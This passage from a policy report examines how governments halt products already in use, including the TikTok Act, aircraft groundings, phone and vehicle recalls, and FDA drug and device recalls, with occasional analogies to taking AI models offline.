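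The app store ban works more slowly than the hosting ban. If an app store drops TikTok, nobody new can install it from there and existing users stop getting updates, so the app gradually degrades, much as Kaspersky's software would have. If the hosting companies drop it, an installed app has no videos to show. The hosting ban is therefore much closer to a disconnection. However, it applies only to hosting within the US, so ByteDance could perhaps have served Americans from computers abroad, probably with a slower and less reliable service.

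A company that broke the Act faced a penalty of up to $5,000 for each US user who accessed the app as a result. The Supreme Court put the number of US users at 170 million, so the theoretical maximum for one company was $850 billion. The government could not use the Act against individual users.

The ban was due to start after 270 days, on 19 January 2025, and would end if ByteDance sold the US operation on terms the president accepted. The president could postpone the start once, by up to 90 days, but only after certifying to Congress that a sale was well advanced and binding agreements were in place. Until the ban began, TikTok also had to give US users a copy of their posts and account data on request.

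The president can extend the Act to other foreign-controlled apps with more than a million monthly users, but only if they let users see what other users post. The Act probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that shows its answers only to the person asking. The government would therefore struggle to use it against an app like DeepSeek's unless Congress amended it.

### The ruling and the brief shutdown

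The Supreme Court upheld the Act without dissent on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. The justices assumed that the law burdened free speech but found that its purpose, keeping Americans' data from China, was unrelated to what people said on TikTok. They called it a "conditional ban" because a sale would lift it. Like Tatel in the Kaspersky case, they let the government act on what a foreign state could do, without proof that it had done so. They said their decision was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate analysis.

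Congress had given companies almost nine months to prepare, but the Supreme Court had about a month to rule after TikTok's application. Justice Gorsuch complained of having "a fortnight" to resolve a major dispute. An order with a deadline of hours would leave judges no time to review it before it took effect.

TikTok went offline in the United States and returned before many users noticed, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). The law had not changed and ByteDance had not sold the app, but Trump, who was about to return to office, had vowed to save it. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown* noted that Apple, Google and the other companies involved would have to decide whether to rely on official assurances despite the threat of massive fines.

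Companies that kept TikTok running took a real risk, because a president's promise not to enforce a law does not cancel its penalties, and this Act states that the attorney general "shall" pursue violations. They had to trust the current administration and, to some extent, the next one.

### A year without enforcement

Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement. Tokmakov (2026), in *TikTok Deal Finalized 2026*, counts five executive orders and three deadline extensions. According to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*, an order of 25 September 2025 paused enforcement for another 120 days, until 23 January 2026. The order also revoked a 2024 memorandum that had delegated the president's powers under the Act to the attorney general, which returned the decision about a sale to the president.

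ByteDance closed a deal on 22 January 2026, one day before the pause ended, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Even if Trump had met every condition for the single 90-day extension, it would have expired on 19 April 2025. TikTok therefore ran for at least 278 days while the Act called for a ban.

Schulze's *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026) reported that the deal gave the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX 15 percent each of a new US company and left ByteDance with 19.9 percent. ByteDance's stake is just under the 20 percent at which the Act treats a company as foreign-controlled. The Act also bars any operational relationship with the former owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm, and it is less clear that the deal met this requirement. Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Completes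 Spinoff to Operate in US* (2026) reported that ByteDance transferred only parts of the US business and that TikTok's global chief executive joined the new company's board. Under the Act, the president judges whether a sale goes far enough, so the president who had declined to enforce the ban also decided whether this sale met its terms.

SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait, but TikTok US is finally a done* (2026) reported that the new company claimed 200 million American users and 7.5 million businesses. The user count may not be comparable with the Court's 170 million, but it is no evidence that a year under an unenforced ban drove people away.

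Kaspersky, with roughly one million US customers, left the US market on schedule, while TikTok, with 170 million users, stayed. Two cases are too few to establish that popularity made the difference, especially since ByteDance had a business that American investors wanted to buy. Fable 5 is a counterexample, since it had a huge audience and Anthropic still obeyed the order against it the same evening. But the model was only three days old, and its users had alternatives. Officials might find it much harder to keep a model offline once people had relied on it for years.

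## Groundings, vehicle suspensions and device recalls

Aviation regulators can get a product out of use more easily than most other regulators. Every airliner is on a national register, and an airline that flies one illegally can lose its licence. Regulators of cars, phones and medical devices often depend on millions of owners to act, and many owners don't.

### How an airworthiness directive binds airlines

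An airworthiness directive is a legal order to correct a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) cites EU rules under which nobody may operate an aircraft covered by a directive except in accordance with it. The FAA can issue a directive when an unsafe condition in one aircraft is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design, so a single incident can be enough.

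The manufacturer usually works out the repair, but the aircraft's operator is legally responsible for making sure it is done. Once the regulator has approved a repair, each aircraft can return to service as soon as the work on it is finished, without waiting for the rest of the fleet.

Operators can ask the regulator to approve a different repair that is equally safe. The FAA also adjusts the conditions on its permits for maintenance flights to suit the danger. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in 2024, the agency's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) allowed such flights only with the cabin unpressurised.

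A directive works less well when nobody knows the cause of the fault, because there is no repair to require. The FAA has a broader power for that situation under 49 U.S.C. 46105(c), which lets it issue orders that take effect immediately in an air-safety emergency. It must then begin a proceeding about the emergency straight away. The FAA used this power to ground the 737 MAX.

### Twenty months for the 737 MAX

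On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA responded with a directive that let the aircraft keep flying but added instructions to the flight manual for pilots to follow if the horizontal stabiliser, the part of the tail that sets the aircraft's pitch, started moving by itself. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

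The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China and the EU had already done so, citing new evidence from the wreckage and better satellite tracking data that showed similarities between the two crashes. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) barred US airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and all other operators from flying it in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could not take off again, so operators had no more than the length of one flight to comply.

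An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate, and a pilot could be fined up to $1,466 per flight or lose their licence. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

The order had no end date and did not make any repair a condition for flying again, because the FAA did not yet know what was wrong. Investigators traced the fault to MCAS, a program that pushes the nose down when the aircraft's angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) is too high. One faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

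The replacement software compares two angle-of-attack sensors and shuts MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and it can't move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to control the aircraft's pitch with the control column alone.

Installing the Boeing 737 MAX's new flight-control software takes about an hour, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). The FAA also required new display software, flight-manual changes, a sensor test and up to 79 hours of rewiring. Its estimates add up to at most 92 hours and about $11,600 per aircraft, or $836,000 for the 72 US aircraft covered, not counting a required test flight. The FAA lifted the grounding after 616 days, so the repair work explains almost none of the delay.

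Most of the time went on redesigning the system and persuading regulators that it was safe. FAA pilots did not complete their test flights until 1 July 2020. The FAA had grounded the aircraft without consulting the public, but before letting it return, the agency published the proposed repairs in August and received about 230 comments. In September it tested the new procedures with regulators from Canada, Brazil and the EU, using airline pilots with different levels of experience. A separate panel, which included experts from NASA and the Air Force, reviewed the MCAS redesign.

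Some commenters wanted MCAS removed, and about thirty addressed whether two sensors were enough, many of them asking for a third. The FAA replied that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS, so the system does not have to keep working after a sensor fails. The agency would not publish Boeing's underlying technical data, because the law protects trade secrets and manufacturers might share less if they expected disclosure. Outside engineers therefore could not check the full analysis behind the design.

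Boeing also gave regulators reason to be careful. In October 2019 it handed over messages in which two employees discussed their dealings with the FAA during the original certification. The FAA (2021) called the substance of the messages "concerning" and said Boeing had found them some months earlier.

The 737 MAX returned to service in stages. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, but airlines still had to repair each aircraft, retrain pilots and service aircraft that had been parked for over a year. The FAA had to approve each US airline's training programme and planned to inspect every newly built MAX in person. Other countries decided for themselves when to let the aircraft fly again.

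Passengers noticed the grounding less than one might expect from its length. BloombergQuint's *Boeing’s Grounded 737 Max*, published in the first months of the grounding, reported that the MAX made up about 3 percent of the main US airline fleet. Southwest, the largest US operator of the MAX, was cancelling about 130 flights a day, but airlines filled many gaps with other aircraft. The effect on Boeing was much larger. Fortune (2020) reported that the company's estimate of the cost had reached $18 billion by January 2020, almost ten months before the grounding ended.

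Few emergency orders have had evidence as strong as the FAA's for grounding the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had delivered 387 MAX aircraft by the end of March 2019, and two had crashed within five months of each other. The FAA's record is weaker for the period between the crashes, when it relied on pilots to cope with a fault it did not yet fully understand.

### Eighteen days for the 737-9

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 over Portland, Oregon. The airline withdrew its 65 aircraft of that model, then cleared 18 of them because its mechanics had recently inspected those planes' plugs during heavy maintenance (airline statement, reproduced in Flightradar24's 2024 timeline). After the FAA issued an emergency directive on 6 January, airlines could no longer rely on their own judgement and had to use an inspection method the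 FAA had approved.

The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) puts the number of grounded aircraft at 171, operated by US airlines or in US territory. The grounding directive puts the number on the US register at 144. It also estimates inspection labour at up to $680 per aircraft and $12,240 for all US operators, but $12,240 would pay for only 18 inspections at that rate. Inspecting all 144 aircraft would cost up to $97,920. Neither total includes repairs or lost flights, so neither is much use for judging what the grounding cost.

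The FAA first expected each inspection to take four to eight hours, but deciding what to inspect took far longer. The FAA approved a method on 8 January, but by the next day Boeing was revising its instructions in response to feedback. On 12 January the FAA required trial inspections of 40 aircraft before it would approve a final procedure. It had the results by 17 January and approved the procedure on 24 January, 18 days after the order.

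Under the final procedure, airlines had to check specific bolts, guide tracks and fittings, inspect both door plugs and retighten fasteners. United and Alaska announced plans to resume flights after the approval, according to Axios' *FAA clears path for Boeing 737 MAX 9 jetliners to fly again* (2024).

On the day it approved the inspections, the FAA (2024) announced that it would not let Boeing expand 737 MAX production until the company fixed its quality-control problems. A six-week audit later found faults in how Boeing controlled manufacturing and handled parts. By deciding on production separately from whether existing aircraft could fly, the FAA could keep pressure on Boeing without keeping airlines' aircraft on the ground. This was possible because the 737-9's door plug was safe as designed and an inspector could check whether each one matched the design, whereas in 2019 the design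 itself was at fault.

### Going back a version on the A320

The A320 order of November 2025 affected many more aircraft than either Boeing grounding, and airlines complied within days. A software update had introduced the fault, which appeared on a JetBlue flight on 30 October, according to EASA. The agency issued its emergency directive on 28 November and gave airlines until 23:59 UTC the next day to fix the flight-control computer. The FAA's matching order gave US airlines no such grace period.

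About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Airbus (2025) announced that fewer than 100 still needed work by 1 December, so airlines had dealt with more than 98 percent in about three days. The count comes from the manufacturer, not a regulator, but it is plausible because airlines were losing money while unrepaired aircraft sat idle.

Airlines could move this quickly because regulators had already accepted an earlier version of the software, which mechanics could load between flights on newer aircraft. The A320 family as a whole was never grounded (ch-aviation, 2025), and aircraft whose computers were sound kept flying throughout. Airbus apologised to passengers for delays but did not say how many flights airlines had cancelled.

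EASA also forbade airlines to reinstall the faulty version on a repaired aircraft or to modify an unaffected aircraft into the dangerous configuration. Otherwise, a mechanic following an older maintenance plan could have restored the fault by installing what looked like the latest update.

The emergency directive named only one acceptable version. In July 2026, after a two-week public consultation in April, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) also allowed later versions, provided that Airbus had approved them for installation and they were not the faulty version. Until then, an airline would have needed special approval to use a newer version.

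Some proposed AI rules would also allow a rollback to an earlier version. The 737 MAX had no earlier version of MCAS without the fault, so Boeing could not roll back and had to design a corrected version.

### The phone that Samsung switched off

The Samsung Galaxy Note 7's battery could overheat and catch fire. After some of the first replacement phones also caught fire, Samsung and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission expanded the recall in October 2016 to about 1.9 million phones in the United States. The recall was voluntary, so owners had no legal duty to return their phones. The US Department of Transportation then issued a binding order banning the phone from aircraft, even switched off and packed in a suitcase, which made it much less useful to people who flew.

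Humphries reports in *Samsung Will Issue an Update to Disable All Galaxy Note 7 Handsets* that owners had returned 93 percent of the recalled phones by early December. If the same share applied to all 1.9 million US phones, owners still had about 133,000. Samsung decided to disable the remaining phones with a software update that would stop them from charging. It planned to release the update on 19 December, but mobile carriers controlled when their customers received it.

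Verizon at first refused to distribute the update that would stop Samsung's Galaxy Note7 from charging. It did not want to cut off people with no other phone "in the heart of the holiday travel season", when they might need to reach family or emergency services, according to eWEEK's *Samsung Galaxy Note7 Software Update to Disable Charging Entirely*. T-Mobile agreed to send the update and described it as a way to keep customers safe.

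Verizon changed its mind on 15 December (Pressman, 2016, *Verizon Now Also Decides To Kill Remaining Note 7 Phones*). It still delayed the update until 5 January, which Verizon (2016) said was to let customers make calls over the holidays. AT&T chose the same date, while T-Mobile chose 27 December and Sprint 8 January (MacRumors, 2016).

Verizon was reasonably concerned that customers whose phones no longer charged would be unable to call an ambulance. But a phone that still worked could start a fire, and the people most likely to lack a second phone were also the most likely to keep using this one. By then, Verizon's customers had been able to exchange the phone for two months. A short delay with repeated warnings was probably a sensible compromise, though it left some owners with a dangerous battery for another 17 days.

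No government agency had ordered the disabling update. It depended on a manufacturer that wanted its phones back and on carriers willing to deliver the software. An owner could presumably have avoided it by keeping the phone off the network.

### Cruise's driverless permits

California could stop Cruise's robotaxis quickly because the company needed state permits to run them. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

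On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test and deploy cars without a human driver, effective immediately. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said the company had not shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video but had connection problems and did not mention the dragging aloud.

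Cruise kept its separate permit to test cars with a safety driver during the suspension, so it could continue developing its software. Passengers lost one of several taxi services in the city. Two days after the order, Cruise also stopped its driverless service in other states, where California had no authority.

In early November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The new version was meant to keep a car stopped after this kind of crash instead of letting it pull over. Cruise ran the fleet itself, so it did not have to persuade owners to bring their cars in.

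The recall did not restore Cruise's permits. The DMV had set no end date for the suspension, and new software could not resolve the agency's complaint that Cruise had misled officials. Cruise resumed some driving with human supervision in 2024, but it had not regained its driverless permits in California when its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Airlines could return an A320 to service by installing a specific piece of software, but Cruise also had to convince a regulator that it would be honest about future crashes.

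### When car owners have to act

An ordinary car recall takes much longer because the cars belong to private owners. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a manufacturer to recall a dangerous car, though manufacturers start most recalls themselves. The manufacturer must notify owners and usually has to repair the car for free. Federal law does not require private owners to bring their cars in.

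Many US car owners never get recalled cars repaired. Average completion rates for recalls have generally fallen between 60 and 75 percent, even though manufacturers have many months to reach owners. At 70 percent, a recall of one million cars leaves 300,000 with the fault. Rates are lower for older cars, which have often changed hands, so the recall letter may go to a previous owner.

The Note 7's 93 percent is high by comparison, but returning a phone is easier than going without a car for a day. Samsung also offered a refund or another phone, and owners had seen pictures of burnt Note 7s. The A320 figure is higher still because airlines could not legally carry passengers in an unrepaired aircraft.

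Congress has applied a rule similar to the airline one to rental car companies. Since 2016, companies with more than 35 rental vehicles have had to take a recalled car out of service until they repair it. Private owners of the same model can keep driving it. This distinction makes enforcement easier, since an inspector can check a rental company's records far more easily than millions of private cars. Carmakers can send some software fixes over the internet, so owners don't have to visit a dealer.

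### Breathing machines without replacements

On 14 June 2021 the Dutch company Philips recalled several models of ventilator and of the machines that keep sleep apnoea patients' airways open at night. Foam inside the machines could break down, and patients might inhale particles or gases from it. The recall eventually covered more than five million devices worldwide.

Philips told people with sleep apnoea to stop using their machines and consult a doctor. It told people on life-sustaining ventilators not to stop using them without medical advice. Philips did not have enough replacements, and other manufacturers could not meet the sudden demand, partly because of a worldwide chip shortage. Many patients waited more than a year, and until then had to choose between a machine that might harm them and no treatment, which can leave people with severe sleep apnoea exhausted and more likely to crash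 a car.

This recall was hardest on the patients it was meant to protect. Someone with mild apnoea could stop using their device for a few months at much lower risk than someone with failing lungs, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised patients to decide with their doctors. Philips later published tests that found little risk of serious harm from the foam, but in 2023 the FDA called for more testing.

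The recall was voluntary, and the FDA used its legal powers mainly to make Philips carry it out properly. In March 2022, nine months after the recall began, the agency ordered Philips to notify patients again because many still did not know about the problem. In May it proposed a second order that would have required Philips to repair, replace or refund the machines. A court-approved settlement in April 2024 restricted Philips' sales of new sleep apnoea machines in the United States until the company met a list of conditions.

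The FDA can also order a recall of a medical device, a power it lacks for most drugs. Under section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it must first find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. It then orders the manufacturer to stop distributing the device and to tell health professionals to stop using it. The manufacturer can have a hearing within ten days, after which the FDA may amend the order to require a recall.

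Congress barred the FDA from using that recall power to take devices back from individual patients, who must instead receive a warning. The FDA also cannot recall a device from hospitals and similar facilities if it decides that removal would endanger health more than continued use. A mandatory recall under this section could therefore have removed Philips' machines from warehouses and some hospitals, but not from patients' homes, where most of the sleep apnoea machines were.

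## Drug and infant formula recalls

The FDA cannot order a recall of most drugs, so it has to persuade the manufacturer to carry one out. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency can warn the public, go to court or, in an emergency, have the drug's approval suspended.

### What the FDA can order

Congress has given the FDA recall powers for one type of product at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *The FDA's Authority to Recall Products* (2010) listed four: infant formula, medical devices, human tissue products and tobacco. Congress added other foods in 2011, controlled substances such as opioids in 2018 and cosmetics in 2022. The FDA can also order recalls of biological products such as vaccines, but its *Investigations Operations Manual 2025* lists no general power over ordinary drugs, so the agency can only request a recall of a blood-pressure pill, for example.

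A House bill, the Recall Unsafe Drugs Act, would have let the FDA order drug recalls. Rosa DeLauro, who supported the bill, complained that the FDA faced "an arduous legal process" when a manufacturer resisted a recall, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

Even where the FDA can order a recall, it usually has to give the company a chance to act first. Under the U.S. Code's *Mandatory recall authority*, the FDA can order a food recall only after giving the company an opportunity to recall the product voluntarily, and only if there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. The FDA issued its first order under this law in April 2018, seven years after Congress passed it, when a company refused to recall kratom products contaminated with salmonella.

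Infant formula has its own rule with a lower threshold. Under the eCFR's *Infant Formula Recalls*, a manufacturer must immediately recall an adulterated or misbranded formula from shops as well as warehouses once the FDA determines that it "presents a risk to human health".

### How a voluntary recall works

Under Part 7 of the FDA's regulations, a company can start a recall itself, or FDA staff can informally recommend one. If neither happens and the danger is urgent, the agency can send a formal request signed by a senior official. By then, according to the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, it will generally have enough evidence to seek a seizure or an injunction. Calling these recalls "voluntary" can therefore be misleading, since the FDA counts a withdrawal as a recall only if the product breaks the law and the agency would otherwise take legal action.

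FDA staff assess how serious and how likely the harm is, and who faces the greatest risk. They then assign the recall to a class:

- Class I: there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or there is a remote chance of serious harm.
- Class III: the product is unlikely to cause harm.

The recall strategy sets how far down the supply chain the recall goes, whether to wholesalers, shops or consumers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company that starts a recall itself writes this strategy, though the FDA can suggest changes. The company notifies its direct customers, who must pass the notice on to theirs.

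If a customer turns a recalled product into something else, the FDA treats the result as a new product that may need its own recall. For example, a bakery that used recalled peanut butter in its biscuits might have to recall the biscuits. This rule lets regulators reach products made from a faulty ingredient, but someone still has to find out who used the ingredient.

Recall notices can also fail after they reach retailers. The FDA has complained that some retailers kept stocking recalled products after being notified, and that some put products returned by customers back on sale.

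### Why officials prefer to negotiate

According to the FDA's procedures manual, recalls protect consumers as well as formal action does and usually work faster, especially when a product is widely distributed. The company knows who bought its product and can write to them the same day. The government would have to go to court to seize the product and then find it in what might be thousands of pharmacies. An injunction could stop further sales but would not retrieve what people already have at home.

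Companies have their own reasons to agree to a recall. When the FDA formally requests one, its staff draft two press statements, one announcing that the company has started a recall and the other that it has refused, and publish whichever is true. A company that refuses also gives injured customers evidence that it kept selling a product after the government had warned it, which could be very expensive in court.

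Negotiation also gives officials time to consider shortages. Under the manual, staff are to determine whether a recall could cause a shortage and to set deadlines according to the danger.

Manufacturers have voluntarily withdrawn many dangerous drugs from the market. A list in the Federal Register (1998) includes three withdrawn between February and June 1998. The FDA can take much longer to formally withdraw approval. The maker of ticrynafen, which damaged patients' livers, stopped selling it in January 1980, but the FDA did not withdraw the drug's approval until May 1996.

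This approach works poorly when the evidence against a profitable drug is in dispute, because the company has little reason to give up the drug. The law allows a stronger measure in such cases, but officials have rarely used it.

### The phenformin suspension

Since 1962 the Secretary responsible for health has had the power to suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". The manufacturer gets an expedited hearing afterwards. Nobody used the power until 1977, when Secretary Joseph Califano suspended phenformin, a pill for adult-onset diabetes.

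Phenformin could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the people who developed it. In evidence described in *Forsham v. Califano* (D.D.C. 1977), FDA staff estimated 0.25 to 4 cases a year per 1,000 users, and therefore 0.125 to 2 deaths. That death rate was 5 to 80 times the rate for other widely used drugs known to kill some patients even when doctors used them properly. The staff expected phenformin to kill 4 to 60 people a month nationwide.

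An FDA advisory committee had already unanimously recommended removing the drug in October 1976, and companies had stopped selling it in Canada and Norway. On 22 April 1977, the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, asked for an emergency suspension. The FDA started ordinary withdrawal proceedings two weeks later, but expected them to continue for six to twelve months after July.

Califano suspended phenformin on 25 July, 94 days after the petition. He let general sales continue for up to another 90 days so that patients could see their doctors and switch treatments. He also arranged for the few patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risk to keep getting the drug.

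If use had stayed constant, the staff's estimates would imply between 12 and 180 deaths during the 90 days, though the real number was presumably lower because patients were already switching. But an immediate stop could have left diabetics without treatment, and switching carried its own risks. *Adverse Reactions in Changing From Phenformin Therapy* (Robinson and Leonard, 1978) describes two patients who had major reactions after switching to another diabetes drug, tolazamide, including an 83-year-old man who came to a Vermont emergency room four days after the change. Two cases can't show how common such reactions were, but they support Califano's decision to let doctors manage the change.

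Seven doctors and six patients sued. They argued that a hazard could not be imminent if officials had known about it for so long, and that stronger label warnings might be enough. On 21 October, two days before sales were due to end, Judge Corcoran refused to block the order. He held that a hazard was imminent if serious harm was likely during the time ordinary proceedings would take, even if there was no crisis. He also held that officials could rely on old data if a new analysis had just shown how large the risk was, and that disagreement among respectable scientists did not make the decision arbitrary.

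The plaintiffs also objected to the 90-day delay, but Corcoran noted that the law says the Secretary "may," not must, suspend a drug immediately. The ruling is a useful precedent for emergency orders because it lets officials declare an emergency and still allow time for an orderly change. But it was only provisional, and Corcoran refused to decide the case for the government without a trial because important facts were still in dispute.

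The FDA withdrew phenformin's approvals on 15 November 1978, almost 16 months after Califano's order. The suspension therefore took the drug off general sale nearly 13 months earlier than the withdrawal alone would have. By the staff's estimates, this prevented about 50 to 770 deaths, assuming use would otherwise have continued unchanged. Even the low end is a substantial benefit, though the range doesn't account for patients harmed by the change of treatment.

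Phenformin then became the standard for judging other drugs. A later Secretary, Margaret Heckler, refused to suspend two arthritis drugs, phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone, and asked for new warnings instead. The Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reports that the FDA estimated 16 deaths per million users for the arthritis drugs, compared with 60 to 1,000 for phenformin. The court record gives a range about twice as high for phenformin, 125 to 2,000 per million, but by either estimate it was several times as dangerous as the arthritis drugs.

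### A vaccine suspended in a day

A separate rule makes biological products easier to suspend. The FDA needs only reasonable grounds to believe that a product is unsafe and a danger to health. The head of its biologics centre can make the decision, whereas only the Secretary can suspend an ordinary drug.

In August 2025 the centre's head, Vinayak Prasad, used this rule against Ixchiq, a vaccine for the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya. The FDA had approved stronger warnings for the vaccine on 6 August. Nine days later, staff found four more reports of serious reactions, all from abroad. On 21 August they asked the manufacturer, Valneva, to stop distributing the vaccine. Valneva did not indicate that it would, and the suspension followed the next day (FDA, 2025).

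Prasad's *Suspension of Biologics License 1909* reports serious reactions in 32 people worldwide. Three had died, one of them almost certainly because of the vaccine. It also cites an FDA comparison of benefits and risks for people travelling to a severe outbreak for six months. For those aged 12 to 64, the FDA found that every 100,000 doses would prevent 41 hospital admissions but cause 485 serious reactions.

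The second number is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memo. Prasad lists seven serious reactions among about 33,000 vaccinated people under 65, or about 21 per 100,000. At that rate, the vaccine would have prevented more hospital admissions than it caused serious reactions. Doctors don't report every reaction, and the estimated benefit may be too high because it assumes that the vaccine is 97 percent effective, which no trial had shown. Even so, the two figures differ by more than a factor of twenty, and Prasad does not explain why. The case for a suspension may still have been sound, but this comparison is weak support for it.

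*Vaccine Suspension* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, argues that a sudden suspension gives the FDA "formidable negotiation leverage", because the company loses its sales at once and has to bargain to get them back. Ordinary withdrawal proceedings put much less pressure on a company because it can keep selling its product until they end. Valneva did not get Ixchiq back on the US market. It asked the FDA to revoke the licence in January 2026, and the agency did so on 29 January, according to the FDA's *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation/Release of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitment* (2026). The agency therefore avoided the contested withdrawal it had planned.

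### Four years of warnings about Vioxx

Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx on 30 September 2004 without a government order, when about two million people were taking it. A trial had found that patients on the drug had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as patients on a placebo.

The first strong warning had come more than four years earlier. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients found that heart attacks were several times as common with Vioxx as with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that Vioxx only looked dangerous because naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right.

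An FDA advisory committee discussed these results in February 2001, but the label did not include information about the heart risk until April 2002. The FDA could not then order a company to change a label, so it had to negotiate the wording. Congress gave the FDA that power in 2007, partly because of Vioxx, and the agency used it for the Ixchiq warnings.

The delay probably did great harm. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They extrapolated from patients of one health insurer, so the total is uncertain, but the harm would be large even if the true total were much lower.

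Under Corcoran's reading of the law, disagreement among scientists would not by itself have prevented an emergency suspension of Vioxx in 2001. Officials would still have needed to show that serious harm was likely, and Merck's explanation was not absurd at the time. It would have been better to require a placebo-controlled trial of heart risk immediately. The trial that eventually exposed the danger was designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel.

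The threat of lawsuits did not make Merck act sooner. The company sold about $2.5 billion of Vioxx in 2003, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion, roughly two years' sales, to settle most of the claims. The threat of liability puts the most pressure on a company when the evidence is already clear, but by then the company has less reason to resist anyway.

### How the valsartan recalls spread

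Merck could take Vioxx off the market with one decision because it was the only manufacturer. Many companies made valsartan, a common drug for high blood pressure, and several of them bought the active ingredient from the same suppliers.

In July 2018 regulators learned that valsartan from Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese supplier, contained NDMA, a probable cause of cancer. The FDA announced on 13 July that three companies would recall tablets made with it. The problem then turned out to be much larger:

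- In August companies recalled tablets containing valsartan from a second supplier, Hetero Labs in India.
- In September the FDA announced that it had found another impurity, NDEA, and stopped imports of drugs and ingredients made at Huahai's plant.
- From October companies also recalled some batches of irbesartan and losartan, two related drugs.
- In November Mylan began recalling valsartan made with its own ingredient, and Aurobindo followed around the end of the year.
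- By March 2019 the recalls included losartan with a third impurity, NMBA.

Regulators had not routinely tested for these chemicals because they did not expect to find them. Once they developed tests, they found contamination at suppliers that had seemed safe a few weeks earlier. Patients who had switched to another company's tablets could therefore face a second recall.

The FDA told patients to keep taking recalled valsartan tablets until they had a replacement. It estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the contaminated drug every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer. Stopping suddenly could cause a stroke much sooner. Researchers later found that more patients in Ontario visited emergency departments with high blood pressure just after the recall.

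In March 2019 the FDA temporarily allowed losartan with up to about ten times its interim limit for NMBA, because removing all tablets above the limit would have caused a shortage. This was a sensible compromise, since the extra risk of cancer over a few months was very small. It shows that a regulator's safety standard can depend heavily on whether people have an alternative.

### One formula plant and a national shortage

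In February 2022 Abbott recalled powdered infant formula made at its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, and stopped production there. The FDA was investigating the illnesses of four infants who had drunk formula from the plant, two of whom had died. Inspectors found Cronobacter, a bacterium that can kill newborns, inside the plant. Genetic tests did not match it to the samples available from the infants, so the link to their illnesses remained unproven. The plant was still unsafe, because areas where infant formula is produced must be free of Cronobacter.

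The FDA received its first complaint about an infant in September 2021 and detailed allegations from a former employee in October, but it did not begin its inspection until 31 January 2022. Abbott announced a voluntary recall on 17 February. The FDA could have required one under its infant formula rule.

Four companies made nearly all the formula sold in the United States. Abbott's share was roughly 40 percent, and its Sturgis plant alone made perhaps a fifth of the national supply. High tariffs and strict labelling rules kept most foreign formula out. WIC, a federal programme that helps low-income families buy food, made the market even less flexible. It paid for about half of all formula, and families normally had to buy the brand of the one manufacturer their state had a contract with.

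By early May, around 40 percent of formula products were out of stock, according to one widely quoted count. Other companies could not quickly replace the output of a plant that size, and parents who stocked up made the shortage worse. It was most dangerous for children with allergies or metabolic disorders, because Sturgis made specialised formulas with few substitutes. The FDA let Abbott release some of this formula to children who urgently needed it, much as Califano had made an exception for some phenformin patients.

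The government allowed WIC families to buy other brands soon after the recall, but most other measures came about three months later. On 16 May the FDA made it easier for foreign companies to sell formula in the United States. Two days later President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which let the government give formula makers priority for ingredients. The first government-arranged flight of foreign formula landed on 22 May, and in July Congress suspended tariffs on formula until the end of the year.

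Abbott also needed permission to reopen its Sturgis plant. On 16 May, a federal court approved a settlement requiring the company to hire an outside expert and correct conditions there under FDA supervision. Production resumed on 4 June, stopped again within two weeks when a storm flooded the plant, and restarted in July. Formula from a reopened plant takes weeks to reach shops, so the shortage lasted well beyond the closure.

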